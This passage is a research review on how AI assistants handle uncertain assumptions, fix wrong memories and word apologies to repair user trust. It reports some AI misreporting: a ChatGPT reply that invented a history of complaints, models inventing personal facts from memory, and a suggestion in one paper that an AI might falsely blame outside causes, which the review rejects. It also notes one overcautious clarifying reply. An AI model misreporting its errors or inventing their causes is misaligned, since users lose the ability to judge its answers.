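- **Ask first:** she spends 0.5 minutes answering, and the assistant then plans from the right city. The cost is 0.5 minutes.

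Asking is the cheapest option here, but only just. The table keeps everything the same except the cost of a mistake.

| Cost of a mistake | Assume silently | State it | Ask first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.1 min | 0.13 min | 0.5 min | Assume silently |
| 3 minutes | 0.6 min | 0.28 min | 0.5 min | State it |
| 10 minutes | 2 min | 0.7 min | 0.5 min | Ask first |
| 1 hour | 12 min | 3.7 min | 0.5 min | Ask first |

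With these figures, staying silent wastes the least time when a mistake would waste less than about 43 seconds, and asking wastes the least when a mistake would waste more than 6 minutes 40 seconds. Stating the assumption is best for mistakes in between.

This comparison depends heavily on the traveller catching 70% of stated errors. If she caught 90%, stating the assumption in the original example would take 0.3 minutes of her time on average, less than asking would. If she caught only 40%, it would take 1.3 minutes. Asking about five such details would take two and a half minutes, and an assistant that stopped to ask while she was asleep might delay the task until morning.

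The assistant also needs to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and its stated confidence is only sometimes reliable. The harm a mistake would do is often easier to judge. For example, booking a non-refundable ticket from the wrong city is clearly worse than suggesting one.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, applies similar reasoning to assistants that take actions. It tells them to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and then ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In its example of what can go wrong, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

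thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier version of the spec, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Both versions leave the hard part, deciding when a question is appropriate, to the assistant.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a complaint about advice they never gave. The update also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records another update in October that gave clearer guidance on memory and personalisation.

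A developer's rules may not cover all its products. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says it does not fully fit some of the company's specialised models.

### How often assistants ask

Older chatbots rarely asked users what they meant. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, using a language model to label what each message did. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns and reworded a request in another 5%.

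The researchers compared these conversations with ones in which a person played the assistant. Users corrected the human assistants in only 3% of turns. Yet the human assistants sought clarification in just 2% of turns, so a low rate of clarification can't by itself explain the chatbots' misunderstandings. The human assistants did ask many more follow-up questions, and a question such as "For how many people?" can prevent a misunderstanding whether it counts as a follow-up or a clarification. The human assistants' tasks may also have been easier to understand.

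Misunderstandings tended to follow one another. In WildChat, users corrected, reworded or restarted in their first follow-up message in 12% of conversations. After one such message, the user's next message did the same 30% of the time. An early error may have caused later ones, but some requests are also hard and go wrong repeatedly.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 real requests. Models from 2024 and early 2025 behaved correctly on 96% of the requests that needed no question, but asked the right kind of question on only 2% of the requests that needed one. Their overall accuracy averaged 23%. A small Llama model reached 54% accuracy when a separate program predicted which requests needed a question and prompted the model to ask one. The researchers had used similar programs to select the test requests, which probably raised that score. Newer assistants ask more often, but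 even Claude Opus 5 asked for fewer than half the details that only a phone's owner knew.

### A form for what the assistant does not know

An assistant can ask about a gap only if it considers that the gap might exist. Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, tried to prompt this with a form in the model's instructions. They named it the Severance Schema, after a television series whose characters know nothing at work about their lives outside. It has six categories, each containing either information about the user or the word "unknown":

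| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Physicality | Health, medicines, energy, physical limitations |
| Temporality | Deadlines, stage of life, recent and coming events |
| Consequences | Finances, fragile relationships, dependants |
| Continuity | Past attempts, recurring patterns, personal history |
| Multiplicity | Simultaneous roles, such as parent, employee and patient |
| Interiority | Feelings that affect what the user needs to hear |

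They tested it on five models: Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, Gemma-4 31B and Qwen3-235B. Ten invented people each asked for advice in 30 scenarios, such as whether to try intermittent fasting or how to start training for a marathon. In the memory conditions, the model also received a short summary of the person, including their age, roles and main health problem. The table gives the range across the five models.

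| | Neither | Schema only | Memory only | Schema and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with an invented personal fact | 0–1.0% | 0–0.3% | 3.7–11.7% | 1.7–4.0% |
| Missing facts mentioned per reply | 1.8–2.6 | 3.5–5.8 | 1.1–2.2 | 2.9–4.2 |
| Replies with harmful advice | 4.7–19.0% | 1.0–10.3% | 2.0–13.0% | 0.7–9.0% |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.0–3.3 | 2.7–3.3 | 3.2–3.9 | 2.9–3.9 |

Memory made the advice more useful and less harmful, but it also increased invented facts and reduced mentions of gaps in every model's output. Adding the schema reversed much of these last two effects but lowered usefulness by about 0.2 points.

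One of the invented people, Amara, was 28 and had occasional chest tightness. With memory alone, Claude Sonnet 4 enthusiastically recommended marathon training to relieve her stress. With the schema added, it brought up her chest tightness and budget before suggesting a plan.

The form itself may explain only part of the improvement. The schema prompts also included instructions to name what the model didn't know, ask if it mattered and consider the person's long-term wellbeing, while the other prompts had none of these. When Litvak and Liu replaced the six category names with meaningless labels such as "SLOT_1", Claude Sonnet 4 still mentioned 5.6 missing facts per reply, compared with 5.8 with the full schema and 2.6 with no schema. If the relabelled prompt kept the other instructions, they could account for much of the improvement.

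The benefits also varied. Litvak and Liu write that the schema cut harmful advice by more than half in all five model families, but Qwen's rate without memory fell only from 14.3% to 10.3%.

GPT-5.2 scored every reply, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored them again as a check. Two people compared 50 pairs of replies on each of two measures, how personalised the replies were and how many gaps they mentioned, and agreed with the model's scores 97% of the time. They did not check the scores on invented facts.

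Asking questions helps only after the user answers them. When the researchers supplied answers to Claude Sonnet 4's questions, usefulness rose from 3.57 to 3.67 with schema and memory together and fell from 3.72 to 3.61 with memory alone, leaving a difference of only 0.06. Litvak and Liu also warn that a list of things to ask about someone's health, money and feelings could help a company collect personal information, so they recommend getting the user's consent.

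### Questions can make users less careful

The calculation assumed that the only drawback of asking a question is the time it takes to answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) found another. Its 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions with an assistant, such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. Each decision had three parts, each with a strict requirement. For half the participants, the assistant first asked about their preferences on two of the parts.

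Each participant received three answers, two of which each broke one requirement. In one scenario, about buying a smart lock, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The faulty answer fit that preference but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when the user needed it within one week.

| | No questions | Questions first |
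|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The assistant's questions raised people's acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so people did not get better at telling them apart. They felt better understood and relied on the assistant more but, as in other cases, their trust in it did not change significantly.

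The effect was strongest in the parts of the task the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of answers with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere, which is close to the 39% accepted by people who got no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled, or that people think an answer is well considered when they see their own preference in it. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

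The questions did help in one respect. Participants who answered them asked for fewer changes based on preference (11% of the assistant's answers, down from 19%), presumably because those answers suited them better.

This could affect the choice between asking and stating. As a rough example, suppose there is also a 20% chance of a different error in the answer, which would again lose the user 10 minutes. If asking makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to accept that error, it adds 0.2 × 0.13 × 10 = 0.26 minutes to the expected loss from asking. The total is then 0.76 minutes, slightly more than the 0.7 for stating the assumption. This supposes that stating an assumption doesn't also make people less careful, which the experiment did not test.

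Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants more thoroughly check the parts they have asked about, since users are likely to check those parts less. They also suggest showing which requirements the assistant has checked. For the smart lock, it could write, "You can install this one yourself, but it will arrive a week after your deadline."

### Finding the assumption that failed

A user's rejection of an answer may show only that something was wrong. Starting again would discard everything the assistant had interpreted correctly. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method called Loci for finding the assumption most likely to be at fault. Loci lists the things the user might have wanted and estimates the probability of each. It then scores each assumption by adding up the probabilities of the possibilities that assumption had ruled out.

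Suppose the assistant assumed that the traveller was leaving from York on a weekday, and she rejects the plan. It now considers three possibilities: Leeds on a weekday (probability 0.5), York on a Sunday (0.3) and Leeds on a Sunday (0.2). The York assumption scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the weekday assumption scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The scores can add up to more than 1 because the assumptions can both be wrong at once.

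Loci then takes the assumption with the highest score. The assistant keeps the assumption if the score is low, drops it without asking if the score is very high, and asks the user if the score is in between. The two cut-offs reflect the same trade-off as before, between the time a question takes and the consequences of being wrong.

The researchers tested Loci on games of Twenty Questions, in which Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user. After a first wrong guess, Loci needed 8.1 further exchanges on average. Checking every assumption, starting with the most recent, took 20.2, and starting again took 41.8. The researchers also had Llama rank its own likely errors. When the assistant checked every suspect assumption with the user, using Loci's ranking took 41% fewer exchanges than using Llama's. This fits the evidence that models are poor at spotting their own mistakes, though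 a stronger model might have done better.

Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want. Such a list is possible for train journeys but much harder for advice about a relationship. Loci also assumes that the user hasn't changed her mind, so it could mistake a new preference for an old misunderstanding.

### Correcting the memory and what depended on it

Once the assistant has found the wrong assumption, a full correction has four steps:

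1. Say what it assumed and where the assumption came from.
2. Correct the answer.
3. Correct the stored memory.
4. Redo anything else that depended on the assumption.

Knowing where an assumption came from helps the user decide what else to check. If the assistant got York from an old address note, other notes from the same period may also be out of date. If the assistant has no record of where an assumption came from, it should say so, unlike the ChatGPT reply that invented a history of complaints about colleagues.

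At the third and fourth steps, the software may fail to detect that a memory needs changing, or it may detect this but replace the memory with another wrong one. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes these failures. The researchers generated a year of emails, calendar entries and other records for invented people. A model then derived 48 facts about each person from these records. Some facts were simple, such as the person's employer. Others were calculated from a definition, such as "important contacts", which might mean everyone the person had met at least a certain number of times in a recent period.

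The researchers then changed some of the records and definitions. The share of changed facts that a memory gets right afterwards is:

share right = (1 − m)·r + m·a

Here *m* is the share of changes the memory misses, *r* is the share of detected changes it gets right after recalculating, and *a* is the share of missed changes it gets right anyway.

A memory system that detected no changes in definitions (*m* = 1) had about 7.5% of the affected calculated facts correct. A second system detected nearly every change and used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to recalculate the facts, but had about 6.7% correct. Despite the similar scores, the first system needed better detection and the second needed better repair. When ordinary software recalculated the facts instead, all of the second system's repairs were correct.

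Simple facts were much easier, and Qwen correctly updated 89% of them after the records changed. An assistant is therefore likely to be more reliable at replacing York with Leeds than at recalculating which station the traveller uses most often. Stronger models also did better on the calculated facts when they had all the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 92% of the changed calculated facts right when it saw every relevant record, but 50% when it saw only a selection.

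Detection can fail even when a memory records its sources. In one version, the software rechecked a fact when its definition changed, or when there was a change in the records or message threads the model had cited for it. It caught every change of definition, but still missed 17% of the changed facts in the test with revised records and 32% in the test with new definitions, mostly because other records later became relevant or dropped out of the period that counted. For example, a note that York is the traveller's usual station might cite only last year's bookings, so her new bookings from Leeds would not trigger a check. Real people's definitions are also vaguer than the ones tested, so both steps may be harder in practice.

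### A poor correction and a better one

Suppose the assistant plans a Monday commute from York, and the traveller replies that she moved to Leeds in May.

In a poor version, the assistant writes, "You're absolutely right, and I'm so sorry for the confusion! There is an 08:05 from Leeds." The new train is correct, but she still doesn't know why the assistant chose York. The old address remains in its memory, and her alarm is still set for the York train.

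In a better version, the assistant writes: "I used York because a note from March gives it as your home. I have changed the note to Leeds. The 08:05 train from Leeds arrives at 09:00. I had set your alarm for 06:15 to catch the York train. Shall I move it to 07:00?"

The second reply covers all four steps. The assistant asks about the alarm because she may have another reason to get up at 06:15. But it must actually have changed the note, or the reply contains a new false statement.

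Google's *Apologies*, guidance for people who design conversational assistants, recommends a brief correction: "Simply make the correction and move on without focusing on the error." It also advises that the assistant take responsibility and never blame the user. A brief correction suits a misheard word, but if the error came from a stored note, moving on leaves the note in place to cause the same mistake again.

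### When users want to hear about a memory

Mentioning the source of every assumption would soon become tiresome, and sometimes hurtful. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them about memory. One wanted the companion to ask before using anything it remembered. Another wanted to edit its memories and mark them as wrong or out of date, and two more talked about inspecting, changing or deleting them. A user can want both to edit what a system stores and to have a say in when it comes up.

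Several participants complained about memories that had once been accurate. Two days after one participant had been in a low mood, a companion asked "are you okay?" while they were happily singing karaoke. Another asked for an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold ones. A third objected to being treated as introverted in every situation. One suggested limiting how long a companion remembers a passing mood, saying "one week is enough."

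Guo and colleagues turned these complaints into a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before using a memory, the model checks whether it is still true, whether the user would permit its use, whether it would improve the reply, whether this is the right moment, and whether it supports the model's conclusion. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without saying so, mentions it, or asks the user first. If the model asks, its question should not reveal a sensitive detail.

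The researchers compared replies with and without the Reconsider instructions in 80 invented scenarios, using five models. Two language-model judges preferred the replies with Reconsider overall, by 15 and 23 percentage points, but the results for GPT and Claude were inconclusive. A follow-up with DeepSeek and Claude compared Reconsider with a prompt that gave the same general advice without the rules about memory. The margins were only 6 and 8 points, and no users rated the replies in either comparison.

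Reconsider could also make a model too cautious. In one scenario, a user who was sleeping badly mentioned "that thing", and the history contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With Reconsider, Grok replied that it couldn't tell which event the user meant and asked for an explanation. Without it, Grok mentioned both possibilities, and both judges preferred that reply. Offering likely answers also makes a question quicker to answer. An assistant unsure where the traveller is starting from could ask, "From home in Leeds, or from your sister's in York?"

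## What apologies and admissions do to trust

After the assistant corrects the traveller's plan, she still has to decide whether to believe its next answer. The wording of the correction may affect her decision. Trust repair is anything a system says or does after an error to restore trust. Most experiments on it compare short messages that account for the error in different ways.

### Five ways to respond to an error

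The main strategies differ partly in whether they place the cause of the error inside or outside the system.

| Strategy | Example | Where it places the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong time." | Inside, if the assistant accepts blame. A bare "sorry" names no cause. |
| Explanation | "I used last year's timetable" or "The operator changed the timetable this morning." | Inside in the first example, outside in the second |
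| Promise | "I will check the timetable next time." | Inside by implication, since the assistant offers to change |
| Denial | "That error was not mine." | Outside, often without naming another cause |
| Announced model update | "A new model has replaced the one that made this error." | Inside the old model |

The last row is open to dispute. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) argue in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* that announcing an update places the cause outside the AI, in a faulty algorithm or faulty training data. Most users would probably consider the algorithm part of the AI. In Weiner's theory of attribution, the user's expectations should depend more on the fact that the cause appears to be gone than on whether it was inside the AI.

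### Same accuracy, different trust

Pareek and colleagues tested an apology, a denial, a promise and an announced update on 300 people. Half judged an AI's identifications of shapes, and the other half its identifications of animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat. Others were almost impossible to judge, such as a ptarmigan or an invented shape called a "Pyrangle". Nobody told the participants whether the AI was right, but they could see that it was wrong when it called a rectangle a circle.

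The pictures came in three sets of ten. The AI was 80% accurate in the first set, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Before the third set, participants saw one of the four messages or no message, with 30 people in each group for each type of picture. Every message acknowledged that their trust had fallen and ended with the hope that they could trust the AI again. The AI was a simulation with scripted answers, so the update was fictitious. A six-second pause after the announcement made the update more convincing.

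Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each set. As accuracy fell, average trust dropped from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. The table shows the statistically adjusted difference in final trust between each group and the group that saw no message.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Announced update | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Apology | +0.3 | +0.3 |
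| Promise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Denial | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The announced update raised trust above its level after the first set. It was the only message that did significantly better than silence, and it also did significantly better than the promise and the denial. The apology came second but did significantly better only than the denial.

All the groups saw an equally accurate AI, so the messages alone must have caused these differences. Trust was higher with the update message than with no message, by about as much as it fell when the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%. A developer could therefore raise users' trust without making its product more reliable.

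The announcement might not have restored trust if the AI had kept getting 80% of the pictures wrong. The AI did improve after the message, and some participants said they trusted it again partly for that reason. The comparison between messages also rests on trust ratings, which do not show whether people accepted more of the AI's answers.

Participants had good reason to take the announcement seriously, because if a new model has replaced the old one, the old model's errors are weaker evidence about whether the next answer will be right. But users can rarely check what an update changed, and a new model may be worse at the task they care about.

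Participants' comments suggest why the denial failed. They had just watched the AI misidentify common shapes and animals, so some took the denial as an attempt to deceive them. One asked, "Who is to blame if not it?!" In response to the promise, some people thought the AI was learning, while others doubted that a machine could make a sincere promise or assumed it had already been doing its best.

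### Should the assistant take the blame?

The apology in that experiment did not say what had caused the errors. Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022), in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, tested apologies that gave a cause. Their 37 participants, mostly young women, each shopped using five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant confused two things with the same name, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, and then fixed the mistake.

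One assistant did not apologise. The other four apologised, either seriously or jokingly, and either accepted the blame, saying they had trouble with words that sound alike, or shifted it, saying the engineering team must have made an error in the previous night's update.

Participants most liked the assistant that apologised seriously and accepted the blame. They gave it 4.26 out of 5 for likeability, compared with 3.81 for the one that didn't apologise and 3.60 for the one that apologised seriously but blamed its engineers. They also considered it more intelligent than the other three that apologised. But they were not significantly more willing to use it again than they were to use the one that didn't apologise. The only significant difference in willingness was between the assistant that didn't apologise (3.81) and the one that apologised seriously but blamed its engineers (3.24).

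Mahmood and colleagues conclude that a bad apology is worse than none, but the apologies also differed in plausibility. "Bow" does have two meanings, whereas a faulty update is an odd explanation for confusing them. People may have disliked a weak excuse more than the attempt to shift blame.

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) found a similar advantage for admitting a mistake that the user had not pointed out. In the experiment, 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a web page, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself corrected the claim.

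| Who corrected Drew | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility, but the experiment cannot establish that, because participants rated Drew only at the end and every group saw a correction. Drew's credibility may have fallen in all three groups, but less when it corrected itself.

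Some of the difference is justified, because a chatbot that finds its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't. One participant said that Drew's willingness to correct itself "makes him appear more honest". But a correction can improve people's opinion of a chatbot by more than the mistake lowered it. Sen and Lee cite research by Bluvstein and colleagues in which agents that corrected their own errors seemed more capable than agents that had made none.

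Two experiments published in *AI & Society* in 2026 found an advantage for apologies that blame outside factors. According to *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of the article by the company OwnYourAI, participants estimated people's weight or attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. After several accurate estimates, the adviser made a large error, then did nothing, only apologised, or apologised and gave a cause. An AI that blamed itself said, for example, that it did not yet support certain features in the image, while one that blamed outside factors said that the information fed into it had not included similar images.

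The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

If a user guesses 60 kg, the AI suggests 80 kg and the user settles on 70 kg, the weight of advice is 0.5. A score of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

A simple apology from an AI adviser did not significantly restore people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it. When the adviser erred and apologised, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. Giving a cause for the error helped restore reliance on the AI for estimates of weight, especially when the cause was external, but made no significant difference for estimates of attractiveness.

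An experiment by Kim and Song, described by Mahmood and colleagues, may explain part of the conflict. Participants dealt with either an agent that had a human picture and called itself "I" or one that had a picture of a computer and called itself an algorithm. Accepting full responsibility worked better for the human-like agent, while partly blaming outside causes worked better for the machine-like one. People may expect a human-like agent to learn from a mistake but think of a machine's abilities as fixed. If so, they would take a machine's admission of an internal fault to mean that the fault will remain. Chatbots call themselves "I", but most users know they are talking to a machine, so it is hard to predict which way they will react.

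The external cause that an assistant blames can also be false. The *AI & Society* paper acknowledges this but suggests that the deception might be permissible in some cases, such as to keep people calm when they depend on a navigation aid. It would harm the traveller. If the assistant blamed a last-minute timetable change for an error that came from its own old data, she would have no reason to doubt its other train times.

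### Preferences, trust and continued use

People may like an apology without trusting the assistant any more. *Who's Sorry Now* asked 162 participants to read short conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot suggested stereotypically female careers, invented a citation or gave the wrong time for a booking. Participants then repeatedly chose between two of these apologies:

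- **Rote:** "I'm sorry", followed by the corrected answer.
- **Explanatory:** an apology that gave the cause, such as a difference in time zones.
- **Empathic:** an apology that acknowledged how the mistake might affect Alice.

Explanatory apologies were the most popular overall and after the wrong booking time. About half the reasons people gave for choosing them mentioned the explanation. After the biased career advice, people preferred the empathic apology. Some thought the explanation, which mentioned biases in the training data, sounded like an excuse.

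There was no statistically clear preference in the invented citation scenario. The chatbot explained that it generates text from patterns in its training data without checking it in real time. This is informative, but it implies that the replacement citation might be invented too. In every version, Alice replied, "Yes, that sounds right," although she had just discovered that the first citation was false.

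Participants had to choose between apologies, so their choices can't show whether any apology was better than none. *Who's Sorry Now* separately asked how willing they were to trust the chatbot's next answer after each type of error. They were more willing after the wrong booking time than after the biased advice or the invented citation.

TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes an experiment that measured both trust and continued use. The 261 participants used a conversational agent that had a simulated failure. The agent then either apologised, asked where it had gone wrong, explained its decision or offered alternatives. The university's illustration of an explanation gives numbers for words such as "jeans" and "missing", apparently showing how much each contributed to the decision.

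All four strategies restored trust to a similar degree, but people were significantly more likely to continue using the agent after it explained its decision or offered options, possibly because these responses help people complete the task. A user who sees that the agent misread "jeans" can reword her request, even if she trusts the agent no more than before.

In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had participants build LEGO cars with instructions from an assistant based on a language model. Participants trusted the assistant significantly more when it told them about its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust. Early admissions tended to work better than late ones.

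Timing also mattered in an emergency simulation. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a study in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building when it tried to repair trust after its error than when it did so during the error. With LEGO, speaking up early also saves work, because a builder who hears about a wrong brick immediately has less to take apart.

### Why the results conflict

These experiments differ in what participants went through and in what the researchers measured.

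| Experiment | Participants' situation | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareek and colleagues | Watched an AI misidentify pictures | Trust ratings | Announced update best, apology second |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Corrected a shopping assistant | Likeability and willingness to use again | Accepted blame was liked best, but did not beat silence on willingness |
| *AI & Society* experiments, from OwnYourAI | Received a bad estimate | Reliance and confidence | External cause restored more reliance on weight estimates |
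| *Who's Sorry Now* | Read about Alice's problem | Choice between apologies | Explanation preferred overall, empathy preferred after bias |
| TU Dortmund | Used an agent that failed | Trust and continued use | Similar trust, more use after explanations or options |
| Klein and colleagues | Built a LEGO car | Trust | Admission better than silence |

Results differed by measure, even within single experiments. In Dortmund, the strategies produced similar trust but different rates of continued use. In the *AI & Society* experiments, giving a cause affected reliance on weight estimates but had no significant effect on confidence. Mahmood's participants liked one apology, but it made them no more willing to return. A developer that chooses apologies by asking users which they like might therefore pick one that does little for trust or use.

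The task also matters. A weight estimate is right or wrong, so a person who has seen a bad one mainly needs to know whether the next will also be bad, and an external cause suggests it may not be. Attractiveness has no correct answer, which makes an error easier to forgive, and reliance on the AI fell less on that task. Biased career advice also raises a moral question, so people may want the chatbot to acknowledge the harm before explaining what caused the bias.

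Reading about an error probably also differs from experiencing one. Alice's readers lost nothing and did not have to use the chatbot afterward, so they could focus on its politeness. Participants who had to make another estimate had more reason to care about accuracy. This explanation is plausible but untested here, because none of these experiments gave the same messages to both readers and users.

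### When the apology has to be repeated

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews earlier work with robots and reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at repairing trust as errors accumulate. When a robot breaks a promise, trust falls more sharply than after simpler repairs.

*When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the usual strategies returned trust to its original level after repeated errors. People may not have had time to regain trust between the robot's mistakes. In an interview with the University of Michigan School of Information, Esterwood said the strategies technically work but called their effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

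People have good reason to respond less to each new apology. The traveller can reasonably believe the assistant when it gives her one wrong time and blames a recent timetable change, but if it gives the same excuse after five wrong times in a month, she should conclude that it cannot keep up with timetable changes.

A chatbot's promises are especially easy to break. An assistant that saves nothing from the conversation may have no way to keep a promise such as "I will always check the Sunday timetable from now on". It would be safer for the assistant to report something it has already done, such as saving an instruction to check.

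### Are chatbot apologies empty?

Even a well-timed apology from a chatbot may not be genuine. In *Chatbot apologies*, the philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots produce the words of an apology only because they echo what people say. On this view, a morally serious apology requires a speaker who can mean the words and be responsible for the wrong, and there is reason to think a chatbot can do neither.

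*Who's Sorry Now*, which the same three philosophers helped write, describes a full apology using a list by the philosopher Nick Smith. Among other things, the person apologising accepts responsibility, has the standing to accept it, commits to reform and feels appropriate emotions such as sorrow or guilt. Smith treats the list as an ideal, and many human apologies fall short of it. A recorded apology for a long wait on the phone meets almost none of the conditions. A chatbot's apology is more fluent than the recording and refers to the particular mistake, so users can more easily take it for a serious one.

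Many users doubt that chatbots have feelings. In *Who's Sorry Now*, about two thirds of the comments on whether chatbots resemble people emphasised that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotion or consciousness. Yet participants who attributed less agency to chatbots were more likely to prefer empathic apologies. Some of Pareek's participants regained trust because the AI seemed regretful, while others pointed out that an AI has no feelings with which to apologise.

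An assistant's admission of error can be useful even if the assistant doesn't feel sorry, as long as it admits errors more often when it has made them than when it hasn't.

Suppose that half the answers users challenge are wrong. If the assistant admits an error in 80% of those cases but also in 20% of the cases in which it was right, then:

chance the answer was wrong, given an admission = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

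The admission has raised the chance that the answer was wrong from 50% to 80%. If the assistant instead admits an error 80% of the time whether it was right or wrong, the chance stays at 50% and the user learns nothing from the admission, as with ChatGPT's apology for the radish advice.

An admission can also give the user useful information. A traveller who is told "I used a timetable from last year" learns which other answers to doubt, provided the statement is true. If the assistant says "I have changed your home city to Leeds", she can check that in its memory settings. Both statements are useful whether or not the assistant is sincere. An honest admission of this kind may reasonably lower her trust in the assistant's train times and raise her trust in its reports about its own mistakes, but a single trust rating would not separate the two.

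The objection about standing is harder to answer, because an apology also suggests who is responsible. In one online experiment, an AI on a team with people made a mistake and then apologised, blaming either itself or outside factors. After the apology, participants tended to assign more responsibility to the AI and less to the humans. Every participant saw an apology, so the shift may have had another cause, such as extra time to think.

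If the AI's apology did shift responsibility from the human to the AI, it could partly offset the tendency that Nyilasy and colleagues found for people to hold a human more responsible when their teammate is an AI. That would be fairer to an employee who had little control over the system. But if responsibility also shifted away from the developer, users would direct their complaints to a program that cannot compensate them or decide to fix itself.

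## Whether flags and admissions stop people accepting wrong answers

An apology or an announced update can restore a user's trust without making the assistant more accurate. If the user then accepts more wrong answers, restoring that trust has harmed them. Researchers can detect this only by counting the answers people accept and reject, which they have done more often for flags than for admissions.

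Explaining why a system might make errors can lead people to rely on it more. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of army terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. That explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

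This kind of explanation gives people a ready excuse for an aid's mistakes but doesn't help them tell which of its answers are wrong. Students who know that shadows can fool an aid, for instance, can blame shadows for its next mistake and keep using it. Likewise, a traveller who has read that chatbots sometimes use old timetables could forgive a chatbot's mistake about the 22:40 and still not check tomorrow's train.

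### Hedging with "I'm not sure, but"

A flag on a particular answer can be more useful, provided the assistant flags the right answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to such flags. Their 404 American participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the replies began with a hedge, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

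The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge, so hedging did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The table converts their accuracy figures into rates of overreliance and underreliance. For the group without AI, it shows how often people gave the same wrong answers as the AI or missed the ones it got right.

| Group and type of reply | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
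|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35.3% | 22.1% |
| AI that never hedged | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, unhedged replies | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, hedged replies | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged replies | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged replies | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Seeing the AI's answers nearly doubled the share of people who ended up with its wrong ones, and hedging reversed only part of that increase. Across all eight questions, people who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and were right 63.9% of the time. With first-person hedges, they agreed 74.8% of the time and were right 72.8% of the time. With impersonal hedges, the figures were 77.6% and 67.9%. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges. People without AI were right more often than any of these groups, at 74.2%, as might be expected when half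 of the AI's answers were wrong.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better, but the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the answer it accompanied, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant change. The first-person group did better overall partly because its members were also warier of wrong answers without a hedge. Perhaps people doubted the system itself when they read "I'm not sure" and the particular answer when they read "it's not clear."

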